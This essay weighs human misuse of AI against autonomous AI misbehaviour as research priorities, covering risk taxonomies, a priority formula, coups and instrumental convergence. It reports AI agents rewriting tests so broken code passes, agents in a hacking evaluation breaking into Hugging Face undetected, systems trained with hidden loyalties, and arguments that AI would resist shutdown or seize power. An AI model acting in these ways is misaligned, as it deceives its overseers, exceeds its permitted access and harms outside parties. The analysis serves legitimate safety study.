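# Human misuse of AI or autonomous misbehaviour by AI: which risk researchers should put first

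## The two risks and what it means to rank them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm because a person directs it to, or it can do harm that nobody asked for. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent both, disagree about which risk should come first when they choose what to study, fund, publish and ask of governments. The order matters because money and trained people are scarce, and keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals takes different work from building one that does what its makers intended.

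Misuse is harm that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause. For example, a fraudster might clone a young woman's voice with an AI program and telephone her father to ask for bail money. The program does what the fraudster wants. Autonomous misbehaviour is a harmful or forbidden action that an AI system takes without its user or developer asking for it. For example, a company might tell an AI system to repair software until it passes its tests, and the system might rewrite the tests so that the broken software passes. This system is an agent, meaning that it uses tools such as a browser or a code interpreter to carry out a task with many steps.

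Alignment concerns whether a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. Misalignment, the failure to try, is one of several causes of autonomous misbehaviour. An agent can also do damage because it lacks a piece of information. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines it more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described such scenarios as hypothetical. The 2026 edition, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, still judged that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but noted that they were improving at autonomous operation and that models more often distinguished test settings from real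 use.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives a more detailed classification. It groups the routes to harm by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile user differ from defences against a hostile AI system. Grouping them by topic, such as hacking or biological weapons, would not show which dangers need similar defences.

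| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI system is an adversary | The system gives wrong answers that survive human checking, and "knows" that they are wrong |
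| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | An agent in charge of a power grid overloads a line, unaware that it needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which they use very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if the reason for it lies inside the system or its training, such as a faulty reward or a goal that the developers would reject. The system need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to pick it out. If the reason lies in the outside world, the harm is a mistake. Their example is a system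 that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, when nobody has told the system about the funeral. On this reading, an assistant that flatters its users is misaligned, and so is a loan-scoring program with a learned bias against a minority.

Shah and colleagues then work only on misuse and misalignment. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely, because ordinary safety engineering (testing, staged release, checks on actions before the system takes them) works well when no adversary is trying to defeat it. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a single developer cannot supply. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a piece from the AI governance research centre GovAI. They argued that some dangers, such as the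 destabilising of nuclear deterrence, do not fit a split between misuse and accident.

The boundaries in the table do not quite match the plain definitions given earlier. Shah and colleagues count a harmful use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, which excludes a government that builds a system for a harmful purpose and then uses it that way. That is still misuse in the plain sense, because an organisation has deliberately directed an AI system towards harm. Autonomous misbehaviour is also broader than misalignment. The agent that burns out a power line has done something harmful that nobody asked for, even if its training was faultless. The areas also overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour.

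Shah and colleagues compare the risks only for severe harm, meaning harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold to society, though a fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below it. Their comparison also concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at or above human level in nearly all intellectual work. They define it as a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, mean future agents with general intelligence, possibly with robotic bodies. Most direct evidence comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and from everyday harms such as fraud. A ranking that holds for those need not hold for catastrophes, and people who argue about which risk is bigger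 often have different sizes of harm in mind.

### Sooner, larger, or easier to reduce

Someone who puts one risk first may mean that it will arrive sooner, that it is larger, or that research can do more about it. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Fraud with cloned voices is already happening, but it may still be a smaller risk than a disaster ten years away. Researchers would have no reason to work on that disaster, however large, if their work could not help.

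Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the same confusion in a related debate, between researchers who study "near-term" and "long-term" problems of AI. They found that the two labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. One of their cases is a dispute between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni responded with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell then pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on when such systems arrive. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important the problem was and how much today's work could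 achieve.

They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's reason is that nobody can worry "productively" about a planet on which no one has set foot. This is a claim about what research can do, although the comparison sounds like one about timing. One example of useful early work would refute it, whereas a forecast that advanced AI will arrive early would do so only if useful work also became possible.

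The strength of the evidence for a risk can also confuse the ranking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on harm from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity as robust, whereas for risks that depend on future capabilities researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Good evidence that a harm exists does not show that it is the largest one, or that more research would reduce it. For most harms, Shah and colleagues would accept releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They reject that strategy for severe harm, where the first observation may come too late. Timing therefore matters. A risk that arrives sooner leaves less time to prepare, but a later one may need ten years of research, which would also have to start now.

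Estimating the size of the misuse risk also requires care, because only the harm that AI adds should count. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available, such as a search engine. A poisoner who would have found the same recipe in a library gets no uplift from the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, marginal risk, for how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

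### What there is to allocate

Research time is the clearest example of a resource that has to be divided between the two risks. An engineer who spends a year on detecting cloned voices cannot spend that year on alignment. Funding is easier to move between topics, but it takes time to train the people it would pay for.

Caution in publishing is different because it prevents other people from doing good with the withheld work. Much AI research is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. A developer can release a model with open weights, which lets anyone run or alter it and cannot be undone. Or the developer can choose structured access, which lets people use a model or dataset under conditions set by its holder. Misuse bears directly on this choice because anything a researcher publishes also reaches hostile readers.

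Political attention is scarce in another way, because a legislature will take up only so many AI questions in a session. Shah and colleagues concede that governance is at least as important as their technical programme, and misuse is an example of why. If one company guards its models and its rivals do not, an attacker will use a rival's model. A rule that binds every developer may therefore do more to prevent misuse than a better safeguard at one of them, so a person could consistently give research hours to misalignment and political effort to misuse.

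### A formula for priority

A short formula connects the claims about probability, size and tractability:

**priority = P × H × R**

P is the probability that the harmful event happens within a set period, and H is the harm if it does, so P × H is the expected harm. R is the fraction of the risk that one more unit of work removes, so P × H × R is the expected harm that the extra unit prevents.

The formula condenses one that 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, uses to compare global problems. The essay *Against neglectedness* sets out its three factors:

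- scale: how much good comes of solving one per cent of the problem
- solvability: what percentage of the problem goes away when the resources spent on it grow by one per cent
- neglectedness: by what percentage one more person, or one more dollar, enlarges those resources

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good that each additional person or dollar does. Scale corresponds to P × H, and R combines solvability with neglectedness.

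The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. The unit of work is one research team for one year.

| | P | H (deaths) | P × H | R | Deaths prevented per team-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Autonomous misbehaviour, case A | 2% | 10 million | 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 4 |
| Autonomous misbehaviour, case B | 2% | 10 million | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |

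A team-year spent on misuse prevents 10 deaths in both cases. Spent on autonomous misbehaviour, it prevents 4 in case A and 20 in case B, so misuse comes first in A and misbehaviour in B. The only difference between the cases is R for misbehaviour, the share of that risk a team-year removes. In both, misuse is five times as probable and misbehaviour has twice the expected harm, so neither fact settles the order. The two risks tie at 10 deaths when R for misbehaviour is 1 in 20,000. Anyone who accepts these values of P and H and still puts misuse first must therefore believe that a team-year removes less than half as large a share of the misbehaviour risk as of the misuse risk.

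R is probably also the hardest of the three to estimate. Past incidents and expert surveys help somewhat in estimating P, and detailed scenarios help somewhat with H, but nobody can observe how much a year of research lowered the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

Many people fall back on neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem already receives, to judge how much one more researcher can add. They reason that returns diminish as a field grows. If every doubling of a field's workforce solves the same share of its problem, R is inversely proportional to the number of people already there, and a newcomer to a field of 100 achieves about ten times as much as a newcomer to a field of 1,000. On that assumption, sending everyone to the higher-ranked risk would be wrong, because R falls as they arrive. The best division makes P × H × R equal for both risks. Given the expected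 harms in the table, and if both fields respond equally well to effort, that means two researchers on misbehaviour for every one on misuse.

The assumption may not hold. A field can be small because nobody knows how to begin, and a crowded field may already have the tools a newcomer needs to be useful. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

The formula also leaves out any effect that work on one risk has on the other, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Suppose that in case B each team-year of work on misbehaviour also raised the misuse risk by 1 in 10,000. That would add 10 expected deaths and reduce the net gain from 20 lives to 10, the same as for work on misuse.

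### A short history of the dispute

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, made deliberate harm a subject in its own right and contrasted it with the unintended harm that the AI safety literature had studied. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not specify whether people or AI systems would cause the extinction. In July 2026 agents in a hacking evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the company found out only about a week later that its agents were the likely attackers.

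## The case for putting human misuse first

People who put misuse first usually argue from the order in which the dangers will arrive. An AI system that harms people on its own account needs the ability to do so and something that drives it to. A system with only the ability is already dangerous, because a person can supply the rest. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do serious harm before they pursue harmful aims of their own.
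2. People with harmful aims already exist.
3. Whatever a rogue AI system could do, a person with a weaker system can therefore do earlier.
4. The danger that arrives earlier should have priority.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made this argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published by fast.ai on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement about extinction. In their view, any harm that people fear from a rogue AI system is far more likely to come from a "rogue human" using AI, and to come much sooner. They also argued for the fourth step. A global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and they suspected that most of the statement's signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee.

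The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, argues that people could use AI to do the harm expected of AGI before AGI arrives. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, an essay for Project Syndicate also published in the Oman Observer, Acemoglu (2024) supposes that AGI arrives at some date T, say 2040, and that no AI system acts for itself before then. If one does, T becomes that earlier date. One year before T, AI systems are almost as capable as AGI, and some person, company or government, which Acemoglu calls Corporation X, controls them. Corporation X can use them for any purpose, including destroying democracy, so the threat that people expect from AGI exists before AGI does. The same reasoning applies to any earlier year, although the systems are weaker the further back one goes.

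Acemoglu concluded that successful alignment would not make people safe, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants will do harm if the owner wants it to. He compared such a system to the car that a driver used as a weapon at the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, an attack that no amount of car safety research would have prevented.

### Criminals, or the people in charge

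The argument leaves open who the dangerous people are. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that large language models lead to AGI, was thinking of criminals and terrorists in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He warned in 2023 that even unreliable, "mediocre" AI could do great damage once many people used it and it had access to other software. He wrote that power matters more than intelligence and often depends on access, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. His worst cases were terrorism that leads to nuclear war and the deliberate spread of pathogens worse than covid-19. Hostile states belong in the same group as criminals, because they too are outsiders who want a capability that its developer does not want them to have.

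Corporation X owns the system, so the safeguards that a developer builds against malicious users do not restrain it. Lazar and colleagues feared such owners as well as the lone rogue human. They wrote that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the company leaders who signed the extinction statement were best placed to do that.

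*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could make it easier to seize a state. Today, anyone attempting a coup needs many soldiers to carry the weapons, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI systems that can do this work remove the need to persuade them. If a head of government has replaced much of the army with AI systems that obey him above the law, he no longer has to rely on soldiers who might refuse an illegal order.

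Forethought's researchers describe three routes to that position. A leader may openly deploy systems that are loyal to him. Someone with access to training may instead give a system a secret loyalty, so that it passes its tests, is deployed in ministries and armed forces, and later acts on that loyalty. Or a small group in a company or government may keep the best systems for strategy, weapons design and hacking to itself, and use them against people who have only weaker ones.

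Acemoglu also describes how Corporation X may enrich its shareholders until inequality undermines democracy, even though the company does not intend this. That is closer to a structural risk than to misuse, because nobody directs an AI system towards the harm. Part of his case for stronger institutions therefore falls outside the comparison between misuse and autonomous misbehaviour.

The two fears lead to opposite advice about access. Someone who fears terrorists wants few people to hold a dangerous system. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, limited the release of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. According to Interos, a supply-chain risk company, concern about misuse led to this decision and to Project Glasswing, which lets large technology, finance and security companies use the model for defence. Someone who fears Corporation X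 will see a group of powerful companies with a hacking tool that nobody else can match.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that limits on the open release of models could hinder rules that make AI systems transparent or prevent monopolies. They had limits against rogue AI in mind, but limits against terrorists would have the same effect. Acemoglu, in *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, asks for antitrust action against the dominant platforms, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for citizens over the data that AI systems depend on, none of which would keep a terrorist from getting a model.

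Some arrangements that fall between keeping a model inside one company and releasing it openly would ease the conflict. Forethought's researchers recommend that several independent bodies share access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that no single group holds them alone. For example, a legislature's auditors and a rival company could both examine a hacking model without its weights reaching a criminal. But each additional holder could leak the weights, so anyone designing such a scheme has to decide whether a leak or sole control by one group is the greater risk.

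### Whether ability comes before misbehaviour

Richards and colleagues support the first step of the argument in detail, at least for extinction. Species have wiped out others by competing for their resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and Richards and colleagues argue that AI on its own can do none of these. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and data centres. A system that killed its suppliers would stop running unless machines had already taken over mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture. Richards and colleagues expect that takeover to take a long time, with a chance for people to intervene at each major stage. A terrorist could use a mediocre AI system to do harm before any of this happens.

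In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the fast.ai article, likewise expect people and organisations to keep control of AI systems far more advanced than today's. They think AI will take decades to spread through high-stakes work, partly because safety rules slow it down. Those rules don't slow down fraudsters as they do hospitals, which is one more reason to expect harmful use before AI systems have much authority of their own.

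However, extinction is the hardest harm for an AI system to cause alone, and the argument's first step looks weaker for smaller harms. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they captured security credentials and ran thousands of actions over a weekend. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that it looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. Nobody had asked the agents to attack, and OpenAI had not yet released the model behind them, so no criminal outside the company had had the chance to order such an attack.

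A defender of the argument can answer that the model had no aims of its own. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal take this view, saying that the agents had learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards. They may well be right, but autonomous misbehaviour requires only a harmful action that nobody asked for, whatever produced it. The July attack is therefore evidence against the argument's first step, unless that step is only about aims, in which case it can be true and still miss much of the danger.

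The attack also bears on Acemoglu's date T, because he moved T forward to the day AI systems begin to act for themselves, if that comes before AGI. If OpenAI's agents count as acting for themselves, T was no later than July 2026. People did control the most capable systems a year earlier, as he said they would, but in that case his argument describes a period that has ended and gives no reason to rank misuse above misbehaviour from now on. If the agents do not count, perhaps because OpenAI had set their task and could switch them off, T is still in the future.

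### How long the lead lasts

Hardly anyone disputes that people with harmful aims exist, and criminals already use AI. But few people have the motives that the worst scenarios require. Many want money and some want to rule a country, but very few want everyone, including themselves, to die. The second step of the argument is therefore well supported for fraud and seizures of power, but much less so for extinction.

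The third step depends on the person getting hold of the system and the system obeying, which the first two steps do not establish. A developer that keeps a model closed, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and monitors its users can delay misuse by outsiders for a long time. These measures do not delay misbehaviour inside the developer's own tests, where the safeguards may be off. The third step is stronger for Corporation X, which has the system from the first day and decides which requests it refuses.

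Suppose, though, that access is no obstacle, and that someone orders every new model to become as powerful as possible and then destroy humanity. The first model able to obey will be dangerous on command no later than it is dangerous unprompted, so the risk from misuse comes first, but perhaps only slightly. To carry out the order, a model would have to make long plans, acquire money and machines, and get past the people who try to stop it. A model with those abilities is a threat even if nobody gives the order. Critics of putting misuse first therefore object that misuse could cause extinction only once systems are capable enough to cause it through autonomous misbehaviour too. If they are right, the time between the two risks emerging is shorter for more severe harms.

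The best answer to them is that extinction is the wrong threshold. Lazar and colleagues asked why the signatories had singled it out. The Breakthrough Journal writers make the same point using a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. They say such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, and that a government or terrorist might start one with help from fairly weak AI. This answer should satisfy people who count every death alike, but it will not satisfy those who think extinction is far worse than the death of nine people in ten because it also rules out all later generations.

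A dictatorship that nobody can overthrow would be another disaster short of extinction, but this kind of misuse may again become possible only shortly before autonomous misbehaviour does. An AI system that can replace soldiers and officials is already very capable, and the person plotting a coup has to trust it. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter could not easily use people to control them.

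Some people go further and argue from the order of events that humanity has to get through the period of misuse before misalignment can matter. Let s be the chance that humanity gets through it with AI development still going, and m the chance that misaligned AI then causes extinction. The overall chance of extinction from misaligned AI is s × m. If m is 15%, purely for illustration, and s is 90%, the overall chance is 13.5%, which is only slightly lower than m. It falls below 5% only if s is less than one third, which means misuse would have to ruin civilisation or halt AI development in more than two cases out of three. Misuse could be a very serious problem and still fall far short of that, leaving the later risk almost as large as before.

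### From "sooner" to "more important"

Even if human misuse caused harm long before autonomous misbehaviour did, that would not settle which risk researchers should put first, because present harm is no evidence against a larger harm later. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised this objection to an earlier article by Acemoglu in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He imagined someone who hears a warning about future famine from climate change, replies that climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about famine.

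The case for putting misuse first is stronger when it rests on what work can achieve rather than on timing. Lazar and colleagues say that people can reduce today's risks now, without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They also doubt that a society that neglects its current AI risks would handle new ones well, and they want institutions that can deal with both. In the formula P × H × R, this amounts to claiming that R, the share of the risk that an extra unit of work removes, is larger for misuse.

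Richards and colleagues give another reason to think that delay would do little harm. Long before a rogue system could do without people, they argue, the automation of mines, power stations and factories would show that the danger was becoming real. They accept some research on extinction in the meantime and object only to making it a global priority. Their argument holds only if there is enough time after those warning signs appear to complete the research.

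They also compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because eternal damnation would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. If a loss is infinite, avoiding it takes priority over everything else at any probability above zero. The comparison is fair only if the probability of extinction is tiny. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, though Franzen does not share the fear. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would be a high priority even without treating the loss as infinite, so the disagreement is about whether Hubinger's estimate is close to right.

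### Acemoglu's doubts about AGI

In his 2024 essay, Acemoglu called it "highly unlikely" that AI was on the path to AGI. This belief may be the main reason he put misuse first, since anyone who holds it will probably do the same with or without a date T. However, he also assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would come, and still concluded that the most immediate danger was people using weaker systems.

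This defends his claim about timing but not a claim about priority. Someone who expects AGI soon can accept everything he says about the year before T and still think the years after T matter more. Corporation X might enslave a country one year and lose control of its own systems the next. To rank misuse first overall, Acemoglu must either rely on his doubts about AGI or give some reason to think that work on misuse achieves more than work on autonomous misbehaviour.

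Acemoglu's policy, at least, does not depend on a low opinion of current AI. In an August 2026 interview reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he dismissed the idea that AI is a "stochastic parrot", a program that produces plausible words with no real capability behind them. He praised the models' progress in mathematical proof, though that is far from expecting AGI. He also said he was very worried about what would happen unless people redirected AI now. He wants AI that makes workers more effective, limits on the dominance of large technology companies, and more power for workers.

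### The argument after the 2026 incidents

The claim that rogue AI was far away became harder to make after the July attack. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

Franzen responded on 21 September that he worried much more about people who train AI systems and send them on destructive missions than about the systems themselves. He argued that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful systems on their side. Neither Lazar and colleagues nor Acemoglu needed the first claim, which makes the position easier to attack because it assumes that intelligence brings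 concern for human beings. Many alignment researchers doubt this. If Franzen is right, a very powerful system would presumably also refuse to help one group of people exterminate another, so the worst kinds of misuse would become less likely too.

A Breakthrough Journal article relies on a more modest claim, that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and points out that every prominent incident involved models in tests that pushed them to their limits. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use the released models, but one of those incidents affected Hugging Face, a real company outside the test.

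ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* also points out that AI can do major harm without ambitions of its own, and warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules. But its example of AI doing such harm is an unreliable system with too much authority and too little oversight. Shah and colleagues' classification counts that as a mistake rather than misuse.

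In late November, Gyges (2026) argued in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that rogue AI does not exist and that people should worry about AI companies instead. Current systems need electricity, hardware and constant maintenance from people, who can unplug them. Gyges says there are, however, systems that somebody forgot to turn off or was not watching, and the solution is to supervise AI companies' work as society already supervises airlines, pharmacists and banks. But people can't unplug a system they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were the likely attackers.

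Gyges and the Breakthrough Journal writers both trace the July attack to human choices. They may be right, but that does not show that misuse should come first. An engineer who leaves an agent unwatched has been careless, but has not directed it to attack anyone. Keeping criminals away from the model would not have prevented the attack. The closer supervision that Gyges recommends is a way to reduce autonomous misbehaviour.

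## The case for putting autonomous misbehaviour first

People who put autonomous misbehaviour first can accept that misuse will do harm sooner. They make four arguments, each about one part of the formula P × H × R, and a reader can accept some without the others. The first is that if a system more capable than people acted against them, people might be unable to stop it or repair the damage, which makes H very large. The second is that almost any goal may give such a system a reason to seek power, which raises P. The last two are about R, the share of the risk that extra work removes. The work may take so long that it has to start well before the danger arrives, and few people are doing it.

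### Harm that nobody can reverse

People can still respond after most disasters. Police arrest terrorists, engineers repair software, and dictators die or lose power. An AI system that could outwit everyone trying to stop it would prevent such a response. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell wrote that the danger lies in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in the journal Science, also lists malicious use and large-scale social harm as extreme risks, but its abstract describes only the loss of human control as irreversible.

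The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other machines, pool what all the copies learned and read most of the internet. He wrote this soon after the release of ChatGPT, when he thought no system yet had such dangerous abilities.

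The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, holds the most pessimistic version of this view. Its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, says that AI development on its present course is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction. In November 2026 MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) "would go catastrophically wrong" if built with current methods and understanding. TVW also presented the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

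A person could also direct a superintelligent system, so scale alone does not put misbehaviour ahead of misuse. Bengio's simplest scenario is one of misuse, in which someone who wants to destroy humanity deliberately builds a rogue system. The argument from scale therefore needs another premise. It could be that even a cruel dictator usually wants subjects, whereas a misaligned system might have no use for people. Or it could be that misaligned systems will be common and genocidal people rare. Instrumental convergence is the main reason to expect misaligned systems to be dangerous.

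### Why almost any goal could lead to power

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence between 2007 and 2014. It does not require an AI system to hate anyone. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, can be almost anything, however capable the system is.
2. Some things help with nearly every final goal, including staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.
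3. A system that plans will therefore pursue these things as instrumental goals, meaning as steps towards something else.
4. People use resources that the system could use, and they may switch it off or retrain it. A system able to take control from them therefore has a reason to do so.

Bostrom calls the first step the orthogonality thesis. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver will not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17, and greater intelligence likewise will not make a system drop a bad objective.

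Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might behave well for years, as long as cooperating with people helped it calculate more decimals. Its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity. Past good conduct is therefore poor evidence of how such a system will act when it has more power.

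Russell argues that an AI system has a reason to avoid being switched off even without an instinct for self-preservation, because being switched off would make it fail at whatever objective it has. He was answering LeCun's objection that AI systems have no reason to develop such an instinct unless people build one in. The same reasoning leads Russell to reject the common suggestion that people could always pull the plug. He argues that a superintelligent system would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it.

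Bengio describes a scenario in which someone asks an AI system to fix climate change but does not make clear enough what counts as harm. The system designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle. This is autonomous misbehaviour even though a person set the goal, because nobody asked for the virus.

### Whether moderate means are enough

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin attacks the claim that extreme power helps with nearly every goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, begins with what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more probable, but this needs something to compare the action with. Suppose that an applicant will get a job only if he does nothing further about it. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it cannot make success more probable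 than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative:

**Doing A rather than B promotes goal G if and only if pr(G | A) > pr(G | B).**

Here pr(G | A) is the probability of reaching the goal G if the agent does A. Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett. For almost any goal Brett might have, he is more likely to reach it by eating people than by eating poison, which would kill him. This is no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to have only those two options.

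Sharadin argues that instrumental convergence has the same weakness. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an AI system will rarely have only those two options. People could even guarantee it a moderate income. The conclusion is frightening only if extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones, which Sharadin says is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to matching it, and concludes that the argument still fails.

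Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that many goals are unlike buying gum. A goal such as "maximise pleasure" is open-ended. Unlike "have fun tonight", it has no limit in time or space, so more resources keep helping. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They also doubt that a system with a more direct way to achieve its goal would forgo seeking power, since it could do both. Drinking water may matter most for staying alive, but people still look after their health in other ways.

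The two positions are closer than they look, and a small calculation shows where they part. Let M be how much of its goal a system can expect to achieve by moderate means, and C how much it can expect once it has taken control. Let s be the chance that an attempt to take control succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing. The attempt is worthwhile for the system only if

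**s × C > M**

| Invented example | M | C | Attempt worthwhile if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended goal (chance of success, %) | 99 | 99.9 | 99.1% |
| Open-ended goal (units produced) | 10 | 90 | 11.1% |

A system with a closed-ended goal does better to leave people in charge unless it is almost certain to win, but with the open-ended goal, a one-in-eight chance of winning is enough to make trying to take control worthwhile. Sharadin's objection is therefore strong wherever people have a real prospect of stopping the system, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply is strong when the system is so superior that s is close to 1. Even then, a system has no reason to take control if doing so wouldn't help it achieve its goal.

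Researchers do not yet know what kind of goals training will produce. Sharadin sees no reason to expect that most of a superintelligent system's goals would need extreme resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base their expectation on what developers will want to build, and they accept that establishing the argument would take extensive empirical evidence.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) raises a narrower objection, to the claim that a rational system will protect its goals from change. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not go against its own aims by no longer pursuing it, because the goal is no longer one of its aims. If this is right, a rational system need not resist retraining, which would make mistakes in its goals easier to correct. The objection does not affect the reasons such a system would have for seeking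 resources and avoiding shutdown.

### Habits instead of goals

Everything so far assumes that an AI system has a goal and plans how to reach it. Critics think a system might instead run on many separate habits that training has tied to particular types of situation. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for good actions and adjust its parameters accordingly. The reward shapes what the system does, but the system need not want reward or anything else. Much quick human behaviour seems to work like this, as when a driver brakes at a red light without working out how braking serves a larger goal.

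A system of this kind might never seek power without limit, because each habit would apply only in its own context and would compete with others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two replies. They first argue that training by reward does not rule out planning, since a network can learn to plan internally when that earns more reward. They expect any system worth calling AGI to be able to plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks.

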